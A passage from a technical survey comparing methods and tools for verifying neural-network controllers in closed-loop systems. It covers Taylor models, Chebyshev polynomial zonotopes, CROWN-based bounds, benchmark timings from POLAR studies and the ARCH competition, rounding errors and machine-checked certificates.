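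After any number of steps, the state has the form c + R·s_I + G·s_J, where s_I contains the initial symbols and s_J the error symbols. This is a linear Taylor model with a zonotope as its remainder, so Wang and colleagues' objection does not apply. Each new error gets a new number, and a command held over several plant steps keeps its symbols. This numbering avoids the problem in JuliaReach's merge, where reusing a variable for two different commands could make separate errors cancel.

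Trapiello and colleagues use the dependence on the initial state to decide where to split. The columns of R show how strongly each initial symbol affects the result, so the algorithm halves the range of the most influential one. For a wide initial set of the double pendulum, the analysis failed without splitting but succeeded in 5.1 seconds with 20 pieces.

The analysis verified Tora from the full initial box used in the competition, without splitting it, and covered 20,000 plant steps of 0.001 in 1.5 seconds. The result applies to a discrete-time approximation of the plant, with no proven bound on the discretisation error. The approximation matters because, with a step of 1, the discretised loop is unstable and violates the specification.

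Those closed-loop results use only the linear version. Trapiello and colleagues tested polynotopes on networks without a plant, where quadratic approximations followed curved output sets closely. Their quadratic for ReLU on [−1, 1] is 0.5y² + 0.5y + 0.0625, with an error of ±0.0625. No quadratic has a smaller error on this interval, and the error band is half as wide as the degree-2 Bernstein polynomial's. On any interval where neither end is more than twice as far from zero as the other, the quadratic's error is at most 3/8 of the best linear approximation's error.

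### Chebyshev polynomial zonotopes

Xie and Alanwar keep polynomial zonotopes as the representation but approximate each smooth function by a Chebyshev interpolant. On the interval [m − w, m + w], they evaluate the function at the N + 1 points

xᵢ = m + w·cos((2i + 1)π/(2N + 2)), with i running from 0 to N,

and take the polynomial of degree at most N that passes through these values. The spacing of these points prevents the large errors that a Taylor expansion can have near the ends of the interval.

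For the sigmoid on [−4, 4], the cubic is about 0.5 + 0.227x − 0.0072x³. The table extends the earlier comparison of cubic approximations by their largest true errors.

| Neuron's input | Taylor | Bernstein | Chebyshev |
|---|---|---|---|
| [−0.5, 0.5] | 0.00006 | 0.00075 | 0.000008 |
| [−2, 2] | 0.047 | 0.031 | 0.004 |
| [−4, 4] | 0.82 | 0.107 | 0.036 |

The Chebyshev cubic is the most accurate on all three intervals, so POLAR's choice between Taylor and Bernstein leaves out a better candidate for smooth neurons. Chebyshev's advantage over Bernstein grows with the degree. At degree 16 on [−4, 4], Xie and Alanwar report errors of 0.035 for Bernstein and 0.000006 for Chebyshev.

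The proof of the error bound uses complex numbers. Where a Taylor series needs a disc without singularities that covers the whole interval, a Chebyshev interpolant needs only an ellipse around the interval, with foci at its ends. If the function has no singularity in the ellipse and its absolute value there is at most M, the error is at most

4M / ((ρ − 1)ρᴺ).

The number ρ measures the size of the ellipse, whose half-height is w(ρ − 1/ρ)/2. The sigmoid's nearest singularities are at ±iπ, so on [−4, 4] any ρ below 2.06 is allowed. On a wider interval the largest allowed ρ is closer to 1 but still above it, so the error still shrinks as the degree rises. The degree needed for a given accuracy grows roughly in proportion to the interval's width.

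The tool computes this bound for several values of ρ, along with a derivative-based bound, and keeps the smallest. For the sigmoid on [−4, 4], the derivative bound is smaller at degree 10, at about 0.009 compared with 0.022 for the ellipse bound. At degree 32 the ellipse bound is smaller, at about 7 × 10⁻⁹ compared with 4 × 10⁻⁷. Even the smaller bounds are well above the true errors, which are 0.00044 at degree 10 and 6 × 10⁻¹¹ at degree 32.

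Xie and Alanwar prove that raising the degree of a Taylor expansion extends its usable input range only up to a limit. For sigmoid inputs around zero, that limit is ±π, while the range of a Chebyshev approximation keeps growing with the degree. At degree 32 and an error tolerance of 10⁻⁶, the largest range they could certify was about ±2.1 with Taylor and ±5.1 with Chebyshev.

In closed loops, the Chebyshev method's advantage appears only when the initial set is much wider than usual. On the published versions of Tora, cruise control and benchmark 1, the Taylor and Chebyshev methods gave sets that agreed to eight digits. Xie and Alanwar also enlarged the initial box for Tora with the sigmoid controller. Up to about 46 times the published width, both methods stayed close to the true set. At 75.5 times, the Taylor enclosure was 3.6 times as wide as the Chebyshev one, and from 82 times the Taylor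 method returned UNKNOWN. Raising the Taylor degree from 4 to 8 did not help. The Chebyshev method still succeeded at 100 times, the largest box tested.

The same thing happened on an oscillator with no network, whose damping term contains 1/(1 + x²). From one initial set, the Taylor enclosure became useless after 17 of 100 steps, while the Chebyshev method proved both the safety and goal properties.

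Splitting the initial set reduces the difference between the Taylor and Chebyshev methods. On the oscillator, the Taylor method needed two pieces to cover a set that the Chebyshev method handled without splitting. For larger sets, the Taylor method needed three pieces where the Chebyshev method needed two, and four where the Chebyshev method needed three.

Such comparisons also depend on the error bounds. In Xie and Alanwar's first runs, the Taylor bounds for sigmoids were 9 to 30 times the true error, and the Chebyshev method could handle initial sets 1.33 to 1.38 times as wide as the Taylor method could. After they tightened the Taylor bounds, this factor fell to 1.09 to 1.22. Both methods are still limited largely by wrapping, because they put the remainder in a new box at every step. Chebyshev interpolation does not help with ReLU, whose kink rules out the ellipse bound, and Xie and Alanwar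 measured slightly worse results with it on ReLU layers.

Their proofs concern a discrete-time map that advances the plant by one step of a standard numerical integrator. Covering the continuous motion would also require a bound on the integrator's error.

### Linear bounds and how they become Taylor models

CROWN encloses a network between two linear functions of its input, valid over a box:

A₁x + b₁ ≤ N(x) ≤ A₂x + b₂.

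CROWN works backwards from the output, which is a weighted sum of the last layer's neurons. For the upper bound, it replaces each neuron that has a positive weight with a line above its activation function, and each neuron that has a negative weight with a line below it. This leaves a weighted sum of the previous layer's neurons, and CROWN repeats the process until only the inputs remain.

CROWN works backwards from the output, which lets errors cancel. Suppose a = max(x, 0) for x in [−1, 1], and the next layer has two ReLU neurons that are always active and compute a + 1 and a + 2. The output is (a + 2) − (a + 1), which is always 1. A forward analysis with degree-1 Taylor models approximates a with an error of ±0.25 and counts that error once for each neuron, so it bounds the output by 1 ± 0.5. CROWN adds up the weights on a before it replaces a with a line. The weights sum to zero, so it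 returns exactly 1.

The two linear functions give a degree-1 Taylor model, with their average as the polynomial and half their largest gap as the radius of the remainder. The gap is linear, so its maximum over the box is at a corner. For a ReLU on [−1, 2], possible bounds are y from below and (2/3)(y + 1) from above. Their average is 5y/6 + 1/3, and their gap is largest at y = −1, where it equals 1, so the remainder is ±1/2.

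Two parallel lines do better here. If both have slope 2/3, the Taylor model is 2y/3 + 1/3 with remainder ±1/3. Shen and Chou therefore require CROWN to use the same slope for the lower and upper bounds, so that A₁ = A₂ and the conversion loses nothing.

One way to meet this requirement is to bound every neuron between parallel lines. The backward calculation then gives the same band as a zonotope analysis with the same lines, because both add up each neuron's error with its total weight in the output. CROWN therefore keeps its advantage over ordinary Taylor-model arithmetic but loses the one it had over zonotopes. JuliaReach's network analysis could provide an equally good linear Taylor model if it kept the dependence on the input.

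### Differentiable reachability on a graphics processor

Shen and Chou's tool, DiffReach, applies these bounds at every control step. It starts from a linear Taylor model of the state in terms of the initial state. It carries the state's remainder through the network as an extra input and encloses it in a box only at the output, so the command is also a linear Taylor model in the initial state. DiffReach then integrates the plant dynamics by Picard iteration, as Flow* does.

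Boxing the remainder at the output loses the link between the error in the state and the matching error in the command. The second step in the one-variable plant therefore gives ±0.375, as in standard Taylor-model arithmetic, whereas keeping the symbols shared gives ±0.325.

In exchange, every operation is a matrix calculation of fixed size, so a graphics processor can analyse many initial sets at once. Analysing a quadrotor took 2.1 milliseconds without splitting the initial set. Splitting it into eight pieces raised the time to 4.8 milliseconds and reduced the enclosure's volume by 70 percent. For six coupled quadrotors with 72 state variables in total, 100 steps took 0.2 seconds, and the enclosure's position ranges were on average 1.37 times as wide as those from dense sampling.

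Long closed-loop runs are still difficult. For a quadrotor with a neural controller, the median enclosure had 1.9 times the volume of the sampled set over the standard horizon and 18.6 times over a horizon five times as long. These medians exclude the 42 percent of runs in which the enclosure became infinite. Splitting the three orientation angles into eight pieces in total reduced the share of infinite enclosures to 24 percent and the volume ratio to 6.2.

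DiffReach can also compute how a small change in the network's weights would change the size of the enclosure. Shen and Chou use this in training by adding the term

λ · log(1 + V)

to the usual loss, averaged over the training runs, where V is the sum of the enclosure's widths over all steps and state variables. ReachNN's retraining loss penalises a bound on the network's steepness, while this term directly penalises the loose enclosures that make verification fail. Training starts with short horizons and lengthens them gradually, because early enclosures can be so large that they make training unstable.

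Shen and Chou compared the resulting networks with normally trained ones on 1,000 random initial sets. The resulting networks were only slightly worse at tracking and prediction, and their enclosures were much tighter. Shen and Chou also trained models of the plant this way and used them for planning. The planner for a robot arm pushing a T-shaped object replanned about ten times per second and penalized plans whose reachable sets were unsafe. The guarantee covers the learned model of the object, so it applies to the real object only if the model's error is also bounded.

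### What CROWN-Reach passes to the plant solver

CROWN-Reach combines CROWN-type bounds with Flow*. Shen and Chou write that earlier combinations of this kind, such as POLAR and CROWN-Reach, typically exchange only intervals. This is wrong for POLAR, which passes a Taylor model to the plant analysis. It also conflicts with the developers' description of CROWN-Reach in Sasaki and colleagues, where the tool combines the linear bounds symbolically with Flow*'s Taylor models. Its plant solver therefore receives a linear function of the state with an error bound, which lets the command cancel against the state.

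The interval criticism may still apply to the network's input. If CROWN-Reach encloses the state set in a box before computing the bounds, the bounds must hold over a larger region and will be looser, as with Sherlock's polynomials. The interval description better fits a baseline that Wang and colleagues built from Flow* and α,β-CROWN, the verifier on which CROWN-Reach is based, because it passed only the network's output range to the plant.

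CROWN-Reach also splits the set of states where the bounds are too loose. It computes the network bounds on a GPU and the Taylor models on CPU cores, and it searches for violations by sampling.

The competing tool immrax propagates polytopes using same-slope CROWN bounds. It assumes the controller updates its command continuously, so its results do not cover the competition's sampled controllers, which hold each command for a full control step.

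## Measured tightness and running time

These tools can be compared by how many properties they settle, how long they take, and how tightly they enclose the reachable set. A tool can do well on one measure and poorly on another. For example, it may run quickly because it stops before settling a property, or it may settle a property with a loose enclosure because the goal region is large. Most published comparisons tabulate verdicts and running times but show tightness only in plots.

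### POLAR against four earlier tools

The 2022 POLAR paper compares POLAR with ReachNN*, Sherlock, Verisig 2.0 and NNV on 28 controllers. Twenty-four of these are for ReachNN's six benchmark plants. The other four are for cruise control, a quadrotor that follows a planned path, the attitude (orientation) of a rotating body, and the 12-variable quadrotor.

POLAR settled (proved or disproved) all 28 properties. Sherlock settled all 6 with ReLU controllers, Verisig 2.0 settled 13 of the 16 with sigmoid or tanh controllers, and ReachNN* settled 20 of the 25 whose controllers output a single command. NNV settled none. The table gives some of the running times in seconds. A dash means the tool did not settle the property, and "n/a" means the tool cannot handle that kind of controller.

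| Plant | Activation | POLAR | ReachNN* | Sherlock | Verisig 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark 1 | ReLU | 13 | 29 | 42 | n/a |
| Benchmark 2 | sigmoid | 10 | 12 | n/a | 11 |
| Benchmark 5 | ReLU | 5 | 117 | 15 | n/a |
| Benchmark 5 | tanh | 31 | – | n/a | 265 |
| Tora | ReLU and tanh | 20 | 1,413 | n/a | n/a |
| Cruise control | tanh | 312 | – | n/a | 5,045 |
| Quadrotor, planned path | tanh | 61 | n/a | n/a | 1,065 |
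| Quadrotor, 12 variables | sigmoid | 1,271 | n/a | n/a | – |

The POLAR paper reports that the tool was on average 8 times as fast as the next fastest tool, and at most 71 times as fast. A few large ratios raise that average, and the median is about 3.6. The factor of 71 comes from the Tora controller with mixed activations, where ReachNN* was the only competitor. ReachNN* ran out of memory on the test machine, so its time was measured on a different computer.

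The 12-variable quadrotor is stronger evidence for POLAR than any of these ratios. POLAR completed all 50 control steps in 1,271 seconds, while Verisig 2.0 needed more than five hours for three steps and failed on the fourth. NNV ran out of memory during the first step. On attitude control, Verisig 2.0 crashed after a few steps, and NNV reached step 25 of 30 by splitting the state space heavily before running out of memory. However, POLAR's developers trained both controllers themselves, and nobody had tuned the other tools for them.

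### Seven tools on thirty tasks

Wang and colleagues introduced POLAR-Express in 2023 and published a larger comparison with it. The comparison covers 30 tasks and adds CORA, JuliaReach, RINO and a baseline that passes α,β-CROWN's output ranges to Flow*. The last column of the table below shows whether each tool lets the command share variables with the state, so that the two can cancel in the plant's equation.

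| Tool | Tasks attempted | Tasks settled | Shared variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| POLAR-Express | 30 | 30 | yes |
| CORA | 28 | 25 | yes |
| Verisig 2.0 | 18 | 14 | yes |
| RINO | 17 | 12 | yes |
| JuliaReach | 28 | 18 | no |
| α,β-CROWN with Flow* | 30 | 2 | no |
| NNV | 29 | 0 | no |

Wang and colleagues classify CORA and RINO as range methods, together with the three tools at the bottom. The results fit the last column better than this classification. JuliaReach does much better than the other two tools without shared variables, probably because it preserves the relations between state variables from one control step to the next, but it failed on every controller for benchmarks 2 and 5.

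POLAR-Express was usually the fastest. The next table gives times in seconds for the tasks each tool settled, with POLAR-Express and Verisig 2.0 running multithreaded.

| Task | POLAR-Express | CORA | JuliaReach | RINO | Verisig 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark 1, sigmoid | 0.9 | 6.7 | 16.9 | 1.0 | 26.6 |
| Benchmark 3, tanh | 4.0 | 2.4 | 17.7 | 6.5 | 31.9 |
| Benchmark 5, tanh | 4.2 | 1.2 | – | 2.7 | 74.2 |
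| Tora, ReLU | 0.3 | 8.6 | 19.6 | n/a | n/a |
| Cruise control, tanh | 2.8 | 3.7 | – | 10.1 | 1,980 |
| Spacecraft docking, tanh | 45.5 | 33.5 | 37.3 | – | – |
| Attitude control, sigmoid | 8.6 | 1.9 | 19.9 | 121.3 | – |
| Quadrotor, 12 variables | 529 | – | – | – | – |

CORA was faster than POLAR-Express on six tasks, than RINO on five, and than JuliaReach on one, spacecraft docking. Its lead on attitude control was more than fourfold. Only CORA produced a usable result on the quadrotor. JuliaReach's enclosure became too large after 25 control steps, and RINO crashed from a division by zero.

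### The interval-only baseline

The baseline with α,β-CROWN settled only two tasks, both disproofs. It was also slow, taking 75 to 507 seconds on each of the six small plants. Wang and colleagues explain that large enclosures slow the analysis of later control steps, even though α,β-CROWN itself is fast.

This result is weak evidence about the quality of CROWN's bounds, because the baseline discards most of the information in them. CROWN-Reach uses the same family of bounds and the same plant solver, Flow*, but passes the solver a linear function of the state instead of an interval. Both have analysed Tora with a sigmoid controller, from the same initial box to the same goal. The baseline took 218 seconds and returned Unknown, while Sasaki and colleagues report that CROWN-Reach proved the property in 7 seconds. The hardware differed, but that does not explain why only CROWN-Reach proved the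 property.

### Why the running times are hard to compare

Wang and colleagues tuned every tool themselves, aiming for enclosures of similar size so that they could compare only the times. This is a sensible design, but it depends on how well they could tune six tools they did not write. NNV, for example, reached no verdict on any task in their experiments, including two Tora tasks on which it stopped after 6 and 10 seconds. Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues (2025) write in *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* that NNV's own developers proved what appear to be the same two properties in 64 and 118 seconds by splitting the initial box into 768 and 384 pieces.

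Settings can matter as much as the choice of tool. According to Wang and colleagues, the single-threaded version of POLAR-Express is exactly the same as POLAR when the network has no ReLU neurons. Both studies used a six-core 2.20 GHz Intel i7 with 16 GB of memory. Yet the times in seconds are very different:

| Controller | POLAR, 2022 | Single-threaded POLAR-Express, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Tora, sigmoid | 30 | 0.75 |
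| Cruise control, tanh | 312 | 4.5 |
| Attitude control, sigmoid | 194 | 10.6 |
| Quadrotor, 12 variables | 1,271 | 1,007 |

If the method is the same, different settings or better code made it up to 69 times faster, which is a larger difference than most of those between tools in either study.

Running times also vary with hardware. On a single core, Verisig 2.0 took 1,512 seconds for the cruise controller on its developers' machine and 5,045 seconds on the POLAR developers' machine.

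JuliaReach's reported times depend on which run is counted. By default, JuliaReach runs each analysis twice and reports only the second run, but Wang and colleagues report the first, to treat all the tools alike. In their test, JuliaReach's times on the six small plants all lie between 16 and 21 seconds, whatever the network or plant, so a fixed start-up time must account for most of each. Wang and colleagues attribute it to memory allocation. Compilation is another likely cause, since Julia compiles a function when a program first calls it. In the 2026 competition, JuliaReach took 0.15 seconds for the sigmoid controller on Tora, compared with 19.5 seconds in Wang and colleagues' test. Both figures are correct, but the start-up time matters much more to an engineer who runs a single analysis than to one who analyses hundreds of initial boxes.

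The tasks may also have changed between papers. ReachNN and the first Verisig both proved that benchmark 4 reaches its goal with the sigmoid and tanh controllers, but six tools disproved both properties in the 2023 comparison. For benchmark 5 with the sigmoid controller, Verisig 2.0 proved the property in its developers' experiments and disproved it in Wang and colleagues'. A sound tool cannot both prove and disprove the same property, so the goal region or the number of control steps most likely changed. For benchmark 4, ReachNN's developers used 5 or 10 steps depending on the controller, whereas Wang and colleagues used 10 for all four controllers. The goal for benchmark 1 is the same in both papers. Comparing running times across papers is therefore risky even when the benchmark has the same name.

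### The alleged errors in CORA

Wang and colleagues also report soundness problems in CORA, which would be more serious than slow or loose results. An unsound tool can declare a dangerous system safe. They describe two cases:

- On benchmark 5, CORA's reachable sets and its simulated trajectories both differed from those of the other tools.
- On the 12-variable quadrotor, CORA's reachable sets did not contain the simulated trajectories.

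The first case could be a modelling mistake. If CORA had loaded a slightly different plant or controller, its simulations and sets would both be wrong for the intended system, but the sets could still be correct for the system it loaded. The second case is harder to explain, because a valid enclosure must contain every trajectory of the system it describes. The enclosure could still be valid if the simulation and the analysis had used different models, and Wang and colleagues do not say whether they ruled this out.

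CORA's developers do not seem to have published a reply. The release notes for version 2025 list improved neural network verification among the new features (CORA, 2024), but this description is too general to show whether either case was fixed.

CORA later verified the quadrotor in the 2025 and 2026 competitions, for the same initial set and goal that POLAR's developers had used. CROWN-Reach, which uses a different method, also verified it in both years, so the result is probably correct. This does not prove that every set CORA computed along the way was valid.

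### The ARCH competition in 2025 and 2026

In the yearly ARCH competition, developers choose the settings for their own tools, and since 2023 the organisers have run all tools on one server with a 64-core AMD EPYC 7742 processor and 995 GB of memory. These practices remove two of the problems above, but the tools still differ in programming language. The organisers state that they do not intend to rank the tools and that the choice of benchmarks may favour some of them.

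POLAR entered the competition in 2022, together with CORA, JuliaReach and NNV. That seems to have been its only entry, since none of its developers is an author of a later competition report. It therefore seems that no competition has compared POLAR-Express with CROWN-Reach or with the current version of CORA.

CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax, JuliaReach and NNV took part in 2025, and all but NNV returned in 2026. Both years used the same 12 benchmarks, which contain 23 properties. Eight of these concern VerticalCAS, an aircraft collision-avoidance system that CORA and JuliaReach handle with custom code, so those results reveal little about the two tools' usual methods. Of the other 15 properties, CROWN-Reach settled 13 in 2026, CORA 12 and JuliaReach 11. NNV had settled 7 in 2025.

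The table gives the 2026 running times, in seconds, for the properties that at least one of the three tools verified, except VerticalCAS and one of the three Tora properties. The number in brackets is how many pieces the developers split the initial set into. A dash means the tool did not verify the property.

| Property | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 3.2 | 2.9 | 0.5 |
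| Tora, ReLU | 9.0 | 2.9 (12) | 66 (240) |
| Tora, sigmoid | 4.7 | 7.1 | 0.1 |
| Car (unicycle model) | 8.0 | 10.5 | 7.1 (21) |
| Single pendulum | 4.1 | 0.6 | 4.1 (12) |
| Double pendulum, less robust | – | 67 (225) | 825 (72) |
| Attitude control | 5.2 | 3.2 | 7.2 |
| Quadrotor, 12 variables | 33 | 3,466 (1,024) | – |
| Navigation, standard training | 412 (split recursively) | 135 (640) | – |
| Navigation, robust training | 2.3 | 22 (25) | 7.6 |
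| Cart-pole | 227 (smaller initial set) | – | – |

No tool is best on every benchmark. JuliaReach is by far the fastest on cruise control and on Tora with the sigmoid controller, but CORA is faster on attitude control and on the robustly trained navigation controller. CORA verified the quadrotor about 100 times faster than CROWN-Reach, but it could not verify or disprove a double-pendulum property that the other two verified. All three disproved the remaining double-pendulum property and the airplane property within seven seconds.

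The networks in the two navigation rows both steer a robot around an obstacle and have the same architecture, but the developers trained one on whole sets of states instead of single points. This training makes CORA's analysis about 180 times faster, and JuliaReach can verify only the set-trained controller.

immrax was the fastest tool on five of its six properties, taking 0.04 seconds for each of two Tora properties, but it was the slowest on the robustly trained navigation controller, at 33 seconds. It also assumes that the controller updates its command continuously, which can change the answer. The single pendulum satisfies its specification when the controller holds each command for 0.05 seconds and violates it under continuous control. For attitude control, the reports contradict themselves. The table of results in each year lists immrax's verdict as falsified, while the text beside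 it says that immrax verified the property.

### What changed in a year, and what remains open

Sasaki and colleagues found the set of solved properties essentially unchanged from 2025. The main change was that JuliaReach ran faster, because its developers had rewritten its Taylor-model libraries after changes to the Julia compiler slowed down the old ones. Its running time fell from 232 to 66 seconds on Tora with the ReLU controller, and from 40 to 14 minutes on the double pendulum. In 2021, the same Tora analysis with the same 240 pieces had taken 34 minutes on a laptop. Hardware and better code therefore made it about 30 times faster, with no apparent change in the method.

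Smaller changes in running time from one year to the next mean little. For example, CORA's time for attitude control rose from 3.4 seconds in 2025 to 5.2 seconds in 2026, while its time for the ReLU controller on Tora fell slightly.

In every 2026 run for which JuliaReach's developers list the settings, they truncated the Taylor models' polynomials at order 1 in the initial state. The plant analysis can also track products and powers of the initial variables, but the developers chose linear models and split the initial set where those were too loose.

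Two benchmarks remain unsolved in their full form. The first is cart-pole, in which a controller must balance a pole and bring the cart to the middle of its rail. The controller acts every 0.02 seconds for ten seconds, so the analysis must pass through the network 500 times. Sasaki and colleagues suspect that each pass adds some overestimation. CORA succeeded only after its developers reduced the initial set to 40 percent of its original width in every variable.

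The second is spacecraft docking, where the permitted speed depends on the square root of the distance to the target. Sasaki and colleagues blame this nonlinear specification, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because JuliaReach proves the same specification when the range of initial velocities is half as wide. The initial set is also very large, with each position anywhere in an interval of length 36. In the docking task that POLAR-Express, CORA and JuliaReach all verified in 2023, each position lay in an interval of length 2 and the velocities were known exactly.

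These benchmarks all use small networks. Every controller has fewer than a thousand neurons and at most five hidden layers. The controllers have up to 12 inputs and, except in VerticalCAS, up to 6 outputs. Verifiers that analyse a network without a plant can handle much larger networks.

### How tight are the enclosures?

Few studies give widths for several tools, and Goubault and Putot's figures are still the clearest. In their comparison, RINO was usually about as precise as Verisig 2.0 and much faster. Wang and colleagues found something similar for POLAR-Express. On the plants with few variables, its plotted enclosures almost coincide with those of Verisig 2.0, and it was between 8 and 47 times faster. On the larger plants, Verisig 2.0's enclosures were much wider or ended early.

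The 2022 POLAR paper also compared tightness using plots, and reported that POLAR gave the tightest sets on all but one of the controllers for the six small plants. Without widths, readers cannot tell whether the differences were large enough to matter.

The competition reports don't give widths either, but they offer indirect evidence of tightness, because a tool with tighter enclosures can handle a wider initial set or split it into fewer pieces. On the quadrotor, CORA verified the full initial range of ±0.4 in six variables, apparently without splitting, while CROWN-Reach needed 1,024 pieces. JuliaReach could verify only a range of ±0.004, a hundred times narrower in each variable. CORA's enclosures must therefore be far tighter than JuliaReach's on this system.

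The tools rank differently on the double pendulum. JuliaReach succeeded by splitting the set into 72 pieces and CROWN-Reach by splitting it into 225, while CORA stopped after 5.6 seconds without an answer. CORA might have succeeded if its developers had split the set too, so its failure shows only that one unsplit run was too loose. Developers also don't have to look for the smallest number of pieces that works. CROWN-Reach analyses its pieces in parallel, so using more of them adds little running time.

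The number of solved properties is the weakest measure of tightness. The cruise control benchmark leaves so much room between the actual and the permitted distance that all five tools verified their version of it in 2025. The car benchmark is much stricter because the trajectories enter the goal only at the last moment. JuliaReach verifies it by evaluating its Taylor model at exactly ten seconds instead of over the last time interval.

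### Rounding errors

Even a correct algorithm can give a wrong result if the computer rounds a bound in the wrong direction. Hellwig and colleagues object that current reachability tools compute in finite precision without an end-to-end guarantee that rounding has not hidden a violation.

Published descriptions suggest that the tools control rounding better for the plant than for the network. Chen and colleagues used a guaranteed interval library in the work that led to Flow*, which CROWN-Reach uses for the plant. JuliaReach's plant analysis uses interval arithmetic and polynomials with interval coefficients. For the network, Sherlock relies on an ordinary floating-point solver. Sasaki and colleagues do not mention rounding when they describe CORA or the network analysis in CROWN-Reach. Because the plant analysis takes the network's bounds as given, a guarantee for the plant alone does not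 guarantee the overall result.

When a program adds 500 numbers between −1 and 1, the standard worst-case bound on the rounding error is about 3 × 10⁻¹¹ in double precision and about 0.015 in single precision, which is common on graphics processors. Actual errors are usually far smaller, but the goal in the cart-pole benchmark is only ±0.001, so a proof in single precision would need to account for rounding explicitly.

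### What a machine-checked certificate adds

Proving that a whole reachability tool is correct would take an enormous amount of work, because its code is long and highly optimised. Hellwig and colleagues instead let an unverified tool find the answer and have the theorem prover KeYmaera X check it. The check does not depend on how the tool arrived at its answer, so a false result cannot pass, although a bug or rounding error in the tool can make the check fail. The check would also catch the kind of error that Wang and colleagues allege in CORA.

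The Taylor model itself is one part of the certificate. Another is a proof that one zonotope lies inside another, which a general-purpose prover handles very slowly. Let the inner zonotope consist of the points c + Gλ and the outer one of the points b + Hμ, where all entries of λ and μ lie in [−1, 1]. The tool looks for a matrix Γ and a vector β such that

G = HΓ and b − c = Hβ,

and such that the absolute values in each row of Γ and β together add up to at most 1. Any point of the inner zonotope is then

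c + Gλ = b + H(Γλ − β),

and every entry of Γλ − β lies in [−1, 1], so the point also belongs to the outer zonotope. Finding Γ and β is a linear program, but checking them takes only a few multiplications and comparisons.

A floating-point solver satisfies the first equation only approximately, and solving the program in exact fractions would be orders of magnitude slower. Hellwig and colleagues therefore allow HΓ to differ from G by up to ε, provided that the row sums stay below 1 by a margin proportional to ε. For example, Γ = 0.9 and β = 0.05 show that [−0.9, 0.9] lies inside [−0.95, 1.05], because their sum is 0.95. If the solver returns 0.900001 for Γ, the sum is 0.950001, which is still below the limit of 0.999999, so the proof is still valid.

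The certificate can also cover unlimited time, whereas the competition's proofs cover at most 40 seconds. If every trajectory that starts in a set S is back in S after one control step and meets no unsafe state in between, then by induction a system that starts in S stays safe forever. Hellwig and colleagues formally prove this argument for a control envelope, which specifies the commands allowed in each state and lets the controller choose any of them.

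One way to extend the method to neural controllers would be to have KeYmaera X check a Taylor model of the network, neuron by neuron. Another would be to prove that the network's command always lies within a certified envelope. The prover would then not have to follow the network through hundreds of control steps, but this approach would need a network verifier whose results are sound despite rounding errors.
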